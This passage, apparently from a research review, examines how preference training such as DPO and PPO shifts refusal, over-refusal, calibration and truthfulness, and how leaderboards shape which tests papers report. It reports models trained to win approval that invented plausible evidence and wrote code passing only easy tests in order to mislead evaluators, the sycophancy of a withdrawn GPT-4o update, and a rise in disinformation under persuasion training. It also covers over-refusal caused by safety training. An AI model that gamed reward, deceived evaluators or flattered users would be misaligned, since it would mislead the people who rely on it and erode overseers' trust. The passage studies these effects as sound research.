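After supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the safety-text version refused slightly less than the web-text version (88.2%), but it kept more of its refusals through DPO. A refusal test on the SFT model therefore can't replace one on the final model. The order of the data also mattered. When Lu and colleagues gave the model safety text followed by more web text, most of the protection disappeared.

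The drop is too large and consistent to be noise. Its average size varied by less than a point across three runs. Lu and colleagues counted refusals by searching for stock phrases, but a trained classifier agreed with 97% to 99% of their labels.

Refusal also weakened in training without preference pairs. When Lu and colleagues used reinforcement learning to teach the web-text version to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers, its refusal rate fell by 16.9 points. Likelihood displacement between similar answers can't explain this, because the arithmetic task had no chosen and rejected answers. A simpler explanation is that further training can weaken a behaviour it never rewards.

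Part of the loss was probably an improvement. OR-Bench-Hard is a set of harmless or borderline prompts that models often refuse. DPO lowered the refusal rate on this set by 13.5 points more in the web-text version than in the safety-text version, a difference similar to the one on harmful requests. DPO seems to have reduced a general tendency to refuse, including refusals that users would rightly dislike. But one model can refuse more harmful requests than another without over-refusing more. When Lu and colleagues repeated the experiment with Pythia-1B, the two versions had almost identical over-refusal rates after DPO (37.8% and 37.7%), but the safety-text version refused 69.1% of harmful requests and the web-text version only 59.0%.

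The web-text OLMo model refused harmful requests less often after ordinary DPO, but there is little sign that it became more helpful. Lu and colleagues report no win rate, and after DPO the model ranked held-out UltraFeedback pairs correctly 49.3% of the time, no better than chance.

The loss is also unlikely to be as large in fully trained models. Lu and colleagues repeated the procedure on a version of OLMo-2-1B trained on about 4 trillion tokens. After DPO, it still refused 99.7% of requests on AdvBench, 70.9% on BeaverTails and 84.7% on XSTest, an average of 85.1%. Its average before DPO can't have been above 100%, so it lost at most 14.9 points, less than half the early version's loss.

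### A fall that was only noise

Self-play methods repeat training over several rounds, so small losses could accumulate. The closest evidence comes from *Phantom Gains* (2026), in which Xu, Yan and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B for three rounds on its own answers to mathematics problems. They fine-tuned the model on answers that were correct or that agreed with a majority of its attempts, without using preference pairs. An initial test suggested that refusal had fallen by 10 points, but Xu and colleagues concluded that the test was too small and the fall was not real.

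A rough calculation shows how this can happen. If a model refuses 90% of harmful requests and a researcher tests it twice with 50 different prompts each time, the standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{2 \times 0.9 \times 0.1}{50}} = 0.06,$$

or 6 points. An apparent drop of 10 points could well be chance. With 500 prompts the standard error would be 1.9 points, and the same drop would be hard to dismiss.

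Testing the same model twice can produce different results. When Xu and colleagues had an untrained model answer the same 200 mathematics problems twice, always picking the most likely next token, 7.5% of the answers changed between right and wrong. Most of the variation came from how the server grouped requests. Refusal tests that use one answer per prompt could have the same problem. Researchers can check for it by testing the starting model more than once.

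### Helpfulness and safety on the same models

Ivison and colleagues measured the helpfulness and safety of Tülu 2 13B after DPO on each of their preference datasets. Their instruction-following score averages IFEval with the two versions of AlpacaEval, so it is mostly based on win rates.

The safety score averages two tests. ToxiGen gives the model prompts designed to elicit hateful text about particular groups, and a classifier decides whether the output is toxic. XSTest has 200 harmful requests and 250 harmless lookalikes. Its score is F1, which combines precision, the share of refusals that were justified, with recall, the share of harmful requests that the model refused:

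$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

F1 penalises both complying with harmful requests and refusing harmless ones, but it doesn't show how often the model made each mistake. Suppose a model refuses 190 of 200 harmful requests and 40 harmless ones, for an F1 of 88%. If training lowers these numbers to 165 and 8, F1 is still 88%, even though the model complies with 35 harmful requests instead of 10.

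| Preference data | Comparisons | Instruction following | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT model) | 0 | 44.2 | 91.8 |
| Chatbot Arena votes, 2024 | 34,269 | 50.7 | 58.1 |
| Chatbot Arena votes, 2023 | 20,465 | 50.8 | 67.3 |
| UltraFeedback, ShareGPT prompts only | 19,948 | 50.3 | 87.5 |
| UltraFeedback, UltraChat prompts only | 9,929 | 48.1 | 89.9 |
| UltraFeedback, full | 60,908 | 52.8 | 91.9 |
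| Anthropic-HH | 158,530 | 45.4 | 93.1 |
| Nectar | 180,099 | 47.8 | 93.1 |

The Chatbot Arena runs are the clearest cases of helpfulness rising while safety fell. Ivison and colleagues suggest that the site's voters generally prefer more toxic answers. Another possible reason is that the votes taught the model to comply, since Pasch found that ethical refusals won only 8% of their comparisons among these voters. The combined safety score can't separate these two effects.

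The votes explain only part of the drop in safety, because the algorithm also made a large difference. When Ivison and colleagues trained on the 2023 votes, safety fell to 67.3 with DPO but only to 79.4 with PPO, about half the loss. PPO's instruction-following score, 49.7, was almost as high as DPO's.

ShareGPT is a collection of ChatGPT conversations that users chose to share. Training on the part of UltraFeedback that uses ShareGPT prompts raised instruction following by 6.1 points and lowered safety by 4.3. The safety score is the average of two tests, so one could have fallen by 8.6 points, or both could have fallen by less.

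The full UltraFeedback dataset includes the ShareGPT prompts, yet it produced a larger gain in instruction following with no loss in safety, so the gain did not require the loss. Other subsets may have offset the effect of the ShareGPT prompts, though only the false-premise questions from FalseQA raised safety on their own, and only to 92.2. Ivison and colleagues ran each subset once, so differences of about a point are not worth explaining.

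Instruction following rose in 13 of the 14 runs in the main comparison, which includes two versions of UltraFeedback. Safety rose in seven runs and fell in seven, but outside the two Chatbot Arena runs it never fell by more than 2.3 points. The UltraFeedback result roughly held for Llama 3 8B, where DPO raised instruction following from 42.6 to 50.4 and lowered safety from 92.8 to 91.7.

Surprisingly, Ivison and colleagues found no loss with UltraFeedback, although Lu and colleagues found a large one. Weaker training doesn't explain the difference, since Ivison and colleagues used the same learning rate and a smaller $\beta$ (0.01 instead of 0.1), which allows more drift. Their model was much larger and had completed its pretraining, and Lu's results suggest that this helps. The scores also measure different things. A general decline in refusal would show up clearly in Lu's results, but it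 could lower Ivison's F1 score much less if the model also stopped refusing harmless requests. Ivison's score of 91.9 is therefore good evidence against a collapse in safety, but not against a moderate loss of refusal. The SOS-Bench safety scores could hide such a loss too.

Preference training on safety data more often makes models refuse harmless requests than weakens their refusal of harmful ones. Cherednichenko and Klypa (2026), in *Suan*, tested models from eight families for safety, over-refusal and answer quality, and found that DPO on safety data made them safer but also more likely to refuse harmless requests and worse at answering. In *Towards Safety Reasoning in LLMs* (2025), one common way of selecting preference pairs raised the share of safe answers to 100%, but the model's answer rate on harmless requests that resemble harmful ones fell as low as 51.82%. The effect varies by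 model. According to *Efficient Safety Retrofitting Against Jailbreaking for LLMs* (2025), DPO on nearly 4,000 safety examples pushed refusals above 20% on two over-refusal tests for Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, while Qwen-2.5-72B-Instruct remained stable.

### Can one reward cover both aims?

Many preference methods use a reward model to pick the winning answer, and its single score has to cover both helpfulness and harmlessness. To test how well this works, Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, trained 54 small reward models on Anthropic-HH, a third on the helpfulness comparisons, a third on the harmlessness comparisons and a third on both. They checked how often each model gave the better answer a higher score.

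The harmlessness-only models learned to favour refusal almost everywhere. They were right on 98.7% of the XSTest pairs that called for a refusal, but on only 5.8% of those that called for an answer. On a difficult set of AlpacaEval pairs, they were right 15.9% of the time, compared with 95.6% for the helpfulness-only models and 94.2% for the models trained on both.

The models trained on both kinds of data thus kept nearly all of the helpfulness-only models' ability on AlpacaEval, but they did much worse on dangerous requests. Tanwar and Atanasova took the pairs that at least one of the two specialised models ranked correctly and measured the share that the combined model also ranked correctly, which they called "retention". On dangerous requests, retention was only 0.43. The harmlessness-only models ranked 95.8% of the dangerous-request pairs correctly, so the combined models can have ranked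 no more than about 45% correctly, even though they had trained on the same harmlessness comparisons.

Average retention was 0.62 on harmlessness tasks and 0.57 on helpfulness tasks, but these averages may exaggerate the conflict. When two specialised models disagree about a pair, one of them must be right, even if only by luck, so a combined model can seem to have lost an ability that neither specialist had. If all three models guessed at random on a set of pairs, retention would be 0.5. This problem does not affect the results on dangerous requests, where the harmlessness-only models were nearly always right.

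Tanwar and Atanasova also looked for the source of the conflict inside the models. Nearly half of the neurons most active for one aim were also among the most active for the other. Copying the activity of these shared neurons into a combined model shifted its scores in opposite directions, depending on whether the activity came from a helpfulness-only or a harmlessness-only model. This is good evidence that the two aims interfere with each other in these models. But all of the models were small ones from the GPT-2 and SmolLM2 families, and larger models may have more capacity to keep the aims separate. Tanwar and Atanasova also did not use any of the reward models to train a chat model, so the effect on refusals is uncertain.

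Results from Ivison and colleagues suggest that a reward model can judge safety poorly without doing much harm. Their 13-billion-parameter reward model trained on UltraFeedback picked the better answer in 52.2% of the safety pairs in RewardBench, a test for reward models, where guessing would give 50%. A reward model trained on a mix of datasets including Anthropic-HH scored 85.9%.

Ivison and colleagues then had the SFT model write 16 answers to each prompt and used the UltraFeedback reward model to select one. The win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 5.0% to 20.5%, while F1 on XSTest hardly changed, from 85.3 to 84.6. The safety score also stayed at 91.8 after PPO training with the same reward model. This may be because the SFT model already refused most harmful requests consistently. If all 16 answers are refusals, even a reward model whose scores don't reflect safety can only select a refusal.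 A reward model that scores compliance above refusal would do more damage with a model that sometimes complies, because it would select the compliant answers.

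## When did preference training make models less truthful or more overconfident?

Many chat models are more confident than their accuracy justifies, and the form of the DPO loss is one plausible reason. But calibration error sometimes falls after preference training, because the model answers more questions correctly while its confidence stays close to 100%. The clearest cases where approval rose but accuracy didn't involved methods other than DPO: reinforcement learning, fine-tuning on winning answers, and the mix of rewards used to train a GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew.

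### Overconfidence in finished chat models

The problem first drew attention with GPT-4. OpenAI's 2023 technical report showed that the model was well calibrated before RLHF but not after. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (Xiao, Hou and colleagues, 2025) describes the effect as universal across models and preference methods.

Newer open models follow the same pattern. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) tested the base and chat versions of six Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models on MMLU. The chat versions had a higher average accuracy (73% against 68%) but a much higher average expected calibration error (ECE), at 0.22 against 0.06. The increase in ECE was smallest for Llama 3.1 70B, from 0.06 to 0.11, and largest for Gemma 3 4B, from 0.06 to 0.42. The Gemma chat model answered 58% of the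 questions correctly, so its ECE would also be about 0.42 if it were certain of every answer.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues ran the chat models with and without the chat format and found that the format caused about a sixth of the average increase. The rest came from training, but the comparison can't show which stage was responsible because developers use SFT, preference optimization and often further reinforcement learning to turn a base model into a chat model. The GPT-4 comparison has the same limitation.

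### Why widening the gap can raise confidence

An invented example shows how DPO could contribute to overconfidence. A question has two possible one-word answers, A and B. The SFT model gives each a probability of 50%, and 70% of annotators prefer A.

If a developer fine-tunes the model to imitate the annotators' choices, the loss is lowest when the model gives A a probability of 70%. The average DPO loss is lowest when $\beta$ times the gap between the two log-ratios equals the log-odds of the annotators' preference. With $\beta = 0.1$, that gap is

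$$h(A) - h(B) = \frac{1}{0.1}\log\frac{0.7}{0.3} \approx 8.47.$$

Training therefore multiplies the odds of A over B by $e^{8.47}$, or about 4,800, and the model gives A a probability of 99.98%. It would give A 70% only with $\beta = 1$. IPO is less extreme, since with $\tau = 0.1$ its optimal gap is 2 and A gets 88%.

Most preference datasets have one label per pair, which has the same effect as unanimous annotators. Under DPO, the optimal gap between the preferred and rejected responses is then infinite, so the gap keeps widening until training ends or other examples counteract this.

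Xiao, Hou and colleagues call this "preference collapse" and argue that it also happens on multiple-choice questions, where the model puts nearly all its probability on one letter, whether or not that letter is right. Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) similarly argue in *Know When You're Wrong* that SFT teaches a model to match the frequencies in its training data, whereas DPO only teaches it to favour one answer over another relative to the reference model.

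The argument shows how confidence can rise but doesn't prove that it must. If A and B are the only possible answers, any probability that B loses has to go to A. If there are other possible answers, even the chosen answer can become less probable as the gap between it and the rejected answer widens, an effect that Razin and colleagues studied as likelihood displacement.

Preference data can also teach a model to sound confident. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) gave reward models two copies of the same RewardBench answer, each with an added line stating a confidence from 0 to 10. One copy stated 7 or more and the other 3 or less. The reward models consistently scored the more confident copy higher, even when annotators had rejected the answer. A DPO model, Tulu 2 7B, showed the same bias when its log-ratios were used as rewards.

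### The same model before and after

Leng and colleagues also isolated the preference stage by comparing SFT models before and after it. When they asked Tulu 2 7B to state its confidence in answers to common-sense questions, the SFT version gave a range of figures, while the DPO version mostly gave high ones.

Their fuller results are for PPO. The table shows results for Llama-3-8B, reasoning step by step, before and after PPO. The last column is the sum of accuracy and calibration error, which equals the model's average confidence if it was overconfident at every confidence level.

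| Test | Accuracy | ECE | Implied average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 54.8% to 73.9% | 0.437 to 0.257 | 98.5% to 99.6% |
| SciQ | 85.6% to 87.9% | 0.094 to 0.086 | 95.0% to 96.5% |
| CommonsenseQA | 71.0% to 73.6% | 0.193 to 0.177 | 90.3% to 91.3% |
| TruthfulQA | 41.7% to 41.1% | 0.444 to 0.473 | 86.1% to 88.4% |
| Object counting | 54.0% to 63.4% | 0.455 to 0.365 | 99.5% to 99.9% |
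| Professional knowledge | 42.4% to 46.4% | 0.464 to 0.431 | 88.9% to 89.4% |

After PPO, the model's calibration error fell on five of the six tests, contrary to Leng and colleagues' summary that PPO made calibration worse. Its implied confidence rose slightly on all six, but it was already nearly certain before PPO, and its calibration error fell because it got more answers right. When it answered without reasoning first, its calibration error fell on four of the six tests. The summary fits Mistral-7B better. When that model answered without reasoning first, its calibration error rose on five tests, though never by more than 1.7 points.

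PPO also improved the preference scores. Llama's MT-Bench grade rose from 7.34 to 8.00 and its Arena-Hard score from 10.0 to 14.6. Confidence rose slightly along with these scores, but calibration error mostly fell.

Xie and colleagues tested DPO more directly by training Qwen3-4B with three methods on the same data, drawn from seven tasks with known answers. They measured ECE and AUROC. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

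| Qwen3-4B | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before further training | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.806 |
| SFT | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.879 |
| GRPO, a reinforcement learning method | 80.6% | 0.135 | 0.809 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.117 | 0.785 |

DPO lowered the expected calibration error (ECE), which Xie and colleagues attribute to the gain in accuracy, but it also made the model's confidence slightly less useful for finding mistakes, as measured by AUROC. The contrast was sharpest on GSM8K, where ECE improved from 0.069 to 0.047 but AUROC fell from 0.773 to 0.629, so a paper that reported only ECE would have presented the result as an improvement.

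The starting model limits what the experiment can show about a normal DPO stage. Qwen3-4B had already been through reinforcement learning, so much of the damage may have come before DPO. SFT's excellent result is also unusual, because the training data included examples of judging whether answers were correct, which ordinary SFT chat data lacks.

In a smaller experiment, *Forward versus Backward* (Nikazad and Ramanujan, 2026) used DPO to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to prefer correct solutions to GSM8K problems over incorrect ones. The model then checked its own answers. Accuracy rose from 83.1% to 86.6%, but the share of wrong answers that the model flagged fell from 67.8% to 44.7%.

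With 350 test problems, those percentages correspond to 40 of 59 errors before training and 21 of 47 after. The standard error of the difference is about 9.5 points, so the 23-point drop is probably real, but its size is very uncertain. The gain in accuracy could be due to chance. The model also wrongly flagged fewer of its correct answers (10.2%, down from 13.4%), which suggests that it had become more likely to approve any answer.

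Nikazad and Ramanujan separately used DPO to train the model to check answers, but the share of errors it caught still fell, to 46.3%. If most of the answers in that training data were correct, the preferred verdict would usually have been a pass, and the model may have learned to pass too many answers. Neither this experiment nor the one by Xie and colleagues included a win rate, so they can't show whether overconfidence makes judges prefer a model.

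### Repairs that leave the win rate alone

Xiao, Hou and colleagues repaired three DPO models by fine-tuning them on 3,000 multiple-choice questions with the correct answers. They then measured the models' win rates and their calibration on other questions from the same sources.

| DPO model | ECE before and after repair | AlpacaEval win rate | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-8B | 0.195 to 0.024 | 21.4 to 22.6 | 44.6 to 45.0 |
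| OLMo-2-7B | 0.156 to 0.054 | 24.2 to 22.9 | 19.4 to 19.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.201 to 0.065 | 26.0 to 26.8 | 18.9 to 18.3 |

Calibration error fell by about two-thirds or more while win rates barely changed, so developers apparently don't have to choose between good calibration and a high win rate. This is the most direct evidence that a win rate contains almost no information about calibration. The two versions of the Tulu model differed by only 1.2 points on AlpacaEval, although one had eight times the calibration error of the other.

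The repair also reduced the Tulu model's error on science questions from a different source, from 0.121 to 0.069. But Xiao, Hou and colleagues tested only multiple-choice questions and deliberately picked poorly calibrated models. The official chat version of Llama-3.1-8B was reasonably well calibrated in their tests, so the starting errors in the table are not typical of every chat model.

Leng and colleagues changed the reward in PPO instead. One of their two methods, PPO-C, asks the model to state its confidence $s$, from 0 to 1, and computes

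$$r = \hat r + 2\,(\hat r - \bar r)\left(s - \tfrac{1}{2}\right),$$

where $\hat r$ is the reward for the answer without its confidence statement and $\bar r$ is a running average of such rewards. Suppose the average is 1 and a weak answer earns 0.4. If the model states a confidence of 0.9, the final reward drops to −0.08, but if it states 0.1, the reward rises to 0.88. For an above-average answer the incentive is reversed.

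On CommonsenseQA, without reasoning first, Llama-3-8B had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.173 after ordinary PPO and 0.046 after PPO-C. PPO-C usefully brought the average confidence down to about the right level, though the model's Arena-Hard score was 13.7, compared with 14.6 after ordinary PPO. The model's confidence was still of little use for telling right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.58 after either method, so a user couldn't rely on it to decide which answers to check. PPO-C's formula also treats a high reward as a sign of correctness, so a reward model's factual mistakes would carry over.

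DPO can also repair calibration if the preference pairs are about confidence. For long answers, *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) builds each preferred answer by lowering the confidence attached to individual false claims and raising it for true ones. The preferred and rejected answers then differ mainly in how well confidence matches truth, so the preference label carries some information about honesty. This method requires knowing which claims are true, whereas an ordinary preference dataset requires only an opinion about which answer is better.

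Two other proposals from 2026 aim to improve calibration and performance together. *TUR-DPO* (2026) gives less weight to uncertain preference pairs and reports a lower ECE than either SFT or DPO, but it computes confidence partly from verifiers and judges, so its ECE does not measure only the model's own confidence. *Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization for Reasoning LLMs* (2026) addresses GRPO training on mathematics, which rewards correct solutions and uses no preference pairs. Under that training, confidence became a worse guide to correctness as accuracy improved. The paper's modified method improved both accuracy and how well confidence tracked correctness in two Qwen2.5-Math models.

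One proposal for reducing overconfidence needs no training. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues presented answers to chat models as either the model's own or the user's, and asked how likely each was to be correct. When the models gave a percentage, their average confidence and their expected calibration error were both 18 points lower for the user's version. The similar drops suggest that the error fell simply because confidence did. The test asked about all four options for each question, three of which were wrong, so almost anything that lowered confidence overall would have reduced the error.

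### When approval rises and correctness doesn't

Chatbot users rarely see the model's probabilities, so they have to judge an answer from its text. After preference training, models showed small losses of world knowledge in SOS-Bench and mostly higher TruthfulQA scores, but neither result shows how convincing their false answers have become. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this by measuring correctness and human approval separately.

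They used PPO to train two 7-billion-parameter models. One answered questions about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens, choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. The other wrote programs. For the question-answering model, they tried two reward models, one trained on general Chatbot Arena votes and one on people's judgments of similar arguments. They rewarded the programming model when its program passed the two easiest tests for the problem, because a pilot study had found that people usually check programs with a few simple tests.

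Evaluators then judged answers from before and after PPO without knowing which was which. Thirty-five people had three minutes for each question and its passage, and ten students had ten minutes for each program. Both groups earned more for correct judgments. In the table, the false positive rate is the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted, counting only problems that both versions of the model got wrong.

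| Task and reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Questions, judgments of arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Programs, two easy tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three experiments. In the second, evaluators ended up doing worse than chance, even though they could read the passage.

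The question-answering model already invented evidence before PPO, but some of it was irrelevant or nonsensical. After PPO, its invented evidence was more plausible and its arguments were more consistent. In one example, it quoted made-up statistics, and an evaluator cited them as a reason for agreeing. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read but passed the evaluators' own simple tests.

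The cause in Wen and colleagues' study was a reward that didn't distinguish correct answers from ones that only looked correct. When they rewarded actual correctness, still using PPO, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often. They also ruled out laziness among the evaluators, who spent slightly longer on programs written after PPO (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests.

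This is strong evidence about the danger of training on approval, but it doesn't directly measure what DPO does to a general-purpose model. The evaluators judged whether an answer was correct, while a win rate comes from judging which of two answers is better. They might also have caught more errors with more time. The run with Chatbot Arena votes is the closest match to ordinary preference training, since Ivison and colleagues used the same kind of data to train Tülu 2 with DPO. Repeating that run with DPO, a stronger model, and an LLM judge alongside the human evaluators would show how far the result extends to the papers in the sample.

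### Training to win over a simulated audience

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, measured misstatements by models they had trained to be persuasive. Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote sales pitches from product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. GPT-4o-mini played an audience of 20 people, each with a different biography, who chose between two messages.

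Training used two methods that rely on preferences less directly than DPO does. Rejection fine-tuning trains the model to imitate the winning message and discards the losing one. Text feedback also trains the model to predict the audience's comments. GPT-4o then compared each new message with the original material and flagged misrepresentations or disinformation. The table shows the results for text feedback.

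| Task | Model | Win rate against untrained model | Messages flagged, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% to 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% to 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% to 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% to 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% to 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% to 5.5% |

The headline figures in the abstract are larger because they are relative changes. The 188.6% increase in disinformation for Qwen on social media is a rise from 17 to about 49 flagged posts out of 1,024, which is still large and consistent. But the 14% increase in misrepresentation for Llama's sales pitches is about three extra pitches. This increase may be noise, because three runs of the same check on the untrained model gave rates from 1.8% to 2.5%.

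Two of the abstract's comparisons also combine results from different runs. The 4.9-point gain in vote share came from Llama with text feedback, but the 22.3% rise in disinformation came from Qwen with rejection fine-tuning, which gained only 2.4 points. The sales comparison mixes Llama's two training methods. In the table, results from the same run mostly support the same conclusion, but Llama's social media posts are a clear exception because they won more often and contained less disinformation.

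El and Zou repeated the experiments with an audience described by age, income and other demographics. Both training methods raised win rates for both models on every task, but misstatements didn't consistently increase. Misrepresentation in sales rose by an average of 18%, while disinformation in elections didn't change on average. On social media, disinformation rose by 77% for Qwen with text feedback and fell in the other three runs. The higher win rates are therefore robust, but the loss of truthfulness depends on the model, the task and the audience.

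One reason training can reward misstatements is that the simulated customers saw only the pitches. In one case the trained model described a watch case as silicone, and the customers couldn't tell that this detail was missing from the product description. Many LLM judges are in a similar position when an answer contains an obscure fact. El and Zou point out that real users might recognise and penalise invented details. In their test of one model's sales pitches, people preferred the trained version in 56.2% of 925 comparisons, but the test didn't measure whether they noticed any false claims.

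### Sycophancy and the GPT-4o update

The best-documented case of sycophancy in a deployed product is a GPT-4o update that OpenAI finished releasing on April 25, 2025, and began withdrawing three days later. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

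OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives a fuller account of the cause. The company trained the model using reinforcement learning with several reward signals. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. It believes the user ratings probably made this worse because people sometimes favour agreeable answers.

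OpenAI checked the update in several ways before releasing it.

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Offline tests, including tests of behaviour | Generally good |
| Trial with a small share of users | Users seemed to like the model |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Some testers felt the behaviour was slightly off |
| Test for sycophancy | None in the release process |

The user trial is the closest equivalent to a win rate, since it included ratings and side-by-side preferences. OpenAI went ahead because of these positive results, despite the testers' doubts, and later called the decision "the wrong call". In its first statement, quoted in Willison (2025), the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

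OpenAI had no sycophancy test in its release process, although its Model Spec already had a written rule against sycophancy and it had discussed the risk internally. It had tests for hallucination and deception, but used them mostly to track progress and seldom to block a release. After the withdrawal, it promised to add sycophancy tests to the release process and to treat such behaviour as a reason to stop a launch.

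The episode shows that a model can do well in preference tests because of the same behaviour that makes it unacceptable. How much the user ratings contributed is unclear, because the evidence is OpenAI's account of its own mistake and the company changed several things at once.

There is less evidence about DPO. Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju asked their Pythia and Llama models whether they agreed with 1,152 statements expressing stereotypes about particular groups. Agreement rose from under 40% before fine-tuning to over 80% after either PPO or DPO, though most of the increase came during SFT. They suggest that preference data, especially data about helpfulness, had made the models more inclined to agree with users.

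A simpler possibility is that the models had learned to say "yes". They also improved on an ethics test that asked whether an action was immoral, where the correct answer was always yes. A habit of answering yes would raise both scores even if the user's beliefs had no effect on the answers. A tester could distinguish between these explanations by asking each question twice, with the user endorsing a different answer each time, and comparing the model before SFT, after SFT and after DPO.

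## What do leaderboards and publication reward?

The leaderboards used in preference optimization papers reward a high win rate and give no credit for honesty, calibration or refusal. Researchers also tend to reuse an earlier paper's tests along with its data and training settings. Both patterns are easy to document, but it is much harder to show that they cause researchers to leave out other tests, because researchers rarely explain in method papers how they chose what to measure.

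### How tests spread from paper to paper

For example, the first table in the SimPO paper, by Meng and colleagues, ranks eight models by length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2. Gemma-2-9B-it, which has only 9 billion parameters, comes first after SimPO training, at 72.4%. A version of GPT-4 Turbo is second at 55.0%, and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus has 40.5%.

Meng and colleagues call their model the strongest open model under 10 billion parameters, but they don't claim that it is better than GPT-4 Turbo overall. Chatbot Arena's human voters ranked it 25th. Still, the table shows why AlpacaEval appeals to a small research group. With one round of training on a free model, a team from two universities could rank above models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

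Meng and colleagues also encourage other researchers to adopt their settings, for "better and fairer comparisons". Many of those settings came from earlier work. For the two models that started without chat training, they followed Zephyr's procedure. For Mistral-7B, they also copied Zephyr's decoding temperature of 0.7, which sets how randomly the model picks each word.

For Llama-3-8B, the SimPO paper ran its own temperature search, trying five values from 0.1 to 0.9, and chose 0.9 for AlpacaEval 2. It ran the search with DPO and used the result for every method, so SimPO gets no unfair advantage over DPO. But this tunes the whole comparison to one benchmark, and a temperature that suits AlpacaEval may not suit a factual test, where more randomness could cause more mistakes.

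POET reused most of SimPO's setup and benchmarks in 2025, continuing a line that runs back to Zephyr in 2023. No paper in that line added a harmful-request test for the models behind the headline win rates.

Researchers have a good reason to reuse a training setup, since they can only isolate the effect of a new loss if they keep everything else the same. But adding a test would leave the comparison intact, so this doesn't explain why they keep the same list of tests. Reusing older papers' win rates can't save them much work either, because all three 2025 teams in the sample changed the judge and had to score the older methods again. Habit and readers' expectations probably explain more, but this is a guess about motives.

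### What gets selected when the win rate decides

Meng and colleagues complain that MT-Bench barely separates one method from another, and find AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard more informative. Their complaint is sensible if the goal is to show that a new method is better. It also suggests why a refusal test might seem unrewarding. AAO tested nine methods on Mistral-7B-Instruct, and all nine gave harmless answers at least 97% of the time. Such a tie helps a developer check whether training did any damage, but it gives researchers no improvement to report for a new method.

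The clearest evidence of selection comes from an appendix that Meng and colleagues added after releasing their Llama-3 models. Users had reported that the models did worse on tests of specific abilities, such as GSM8K (school mathematics) and MMLU (general knowledge), so the team trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct again at different learning rates, which set how far each training step moves the model.

| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | GSM8K | MMLU |
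|---|---|---|---|
| Before SimPO | 26.0% | 78.5% | 61.7% |
| Learning rate 0.0000004 | 38.8% | 77.9% | 62.6% |
| Learning rate 0.0000005 | 44.6% | 77.0% | 62.3% |
| Learning rate 0.000001 (released) | 53.7% | 57.4% | 54.9% |

At the middle rate, SimPO raised the win rate by 18.6 points and lowered the mathematics score by 1.5. Doubling the rate added another 9.1 points to the win rate but lowered the mathematics score by 19.6 and the general knowledge score by 7.4. The released model had the highest win rate and the largest drops in both scores.

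Meng and colleagues had already tried the middle rate in their original search for training settings, but they chose the highest one. They don't state which score they based the choice on, but chat benchmarks are the most likely candidate. A team that gave equal weight to mathematics would surely have chosen a lower rate.

They also tried the published remedy for the mathematics problem, which is to add a supervised term to the loss. The GSM8K score, measured in a different test format, rose from 55.7% to 64.1%, but the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval fell from 53.7% to 41.4%. This gives anyone competing on AlpacaEval a reason to leave the term out.

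Gemma-2-9B-it's scores on GSM8K and MMLU, by contrast, held up after SimPO, and the learning rate made little difference, so a high win rate doesn't always come with such a drop. The Llama case matters because outsiders could run the mathematics tests and complain. If refusal had fallen by 20 points at the highest learning rate, the same search would have made the same choice, and no one would have known without running a refusal test.

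### Did papers drop TruthfulQA when the leaderboard did?

If authors choose tests because a popular leaderboard includes them, we would expect them to stop reporting a test once the leaderboard removes it. Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard allows a rough check. Its first version averaged six tests, including TruthfulQA, and the 2024 revision replaced all six with harder ones.

In the sample of seven method papers, two of the four from before the revision report TruthfulQA (Zephyr and SimPO), as do two of the three from 2025 (POET and MetaAPO). In *When Data Is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) compared five public preference datasets and combined the best parts into a new one. They evaluated with two coding tests and the six tests from each version of the leaderboard, the older of which includes TruthfulQA. They also had a language model label each training example for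 safety, but none of their listed tests covers harmful requests.

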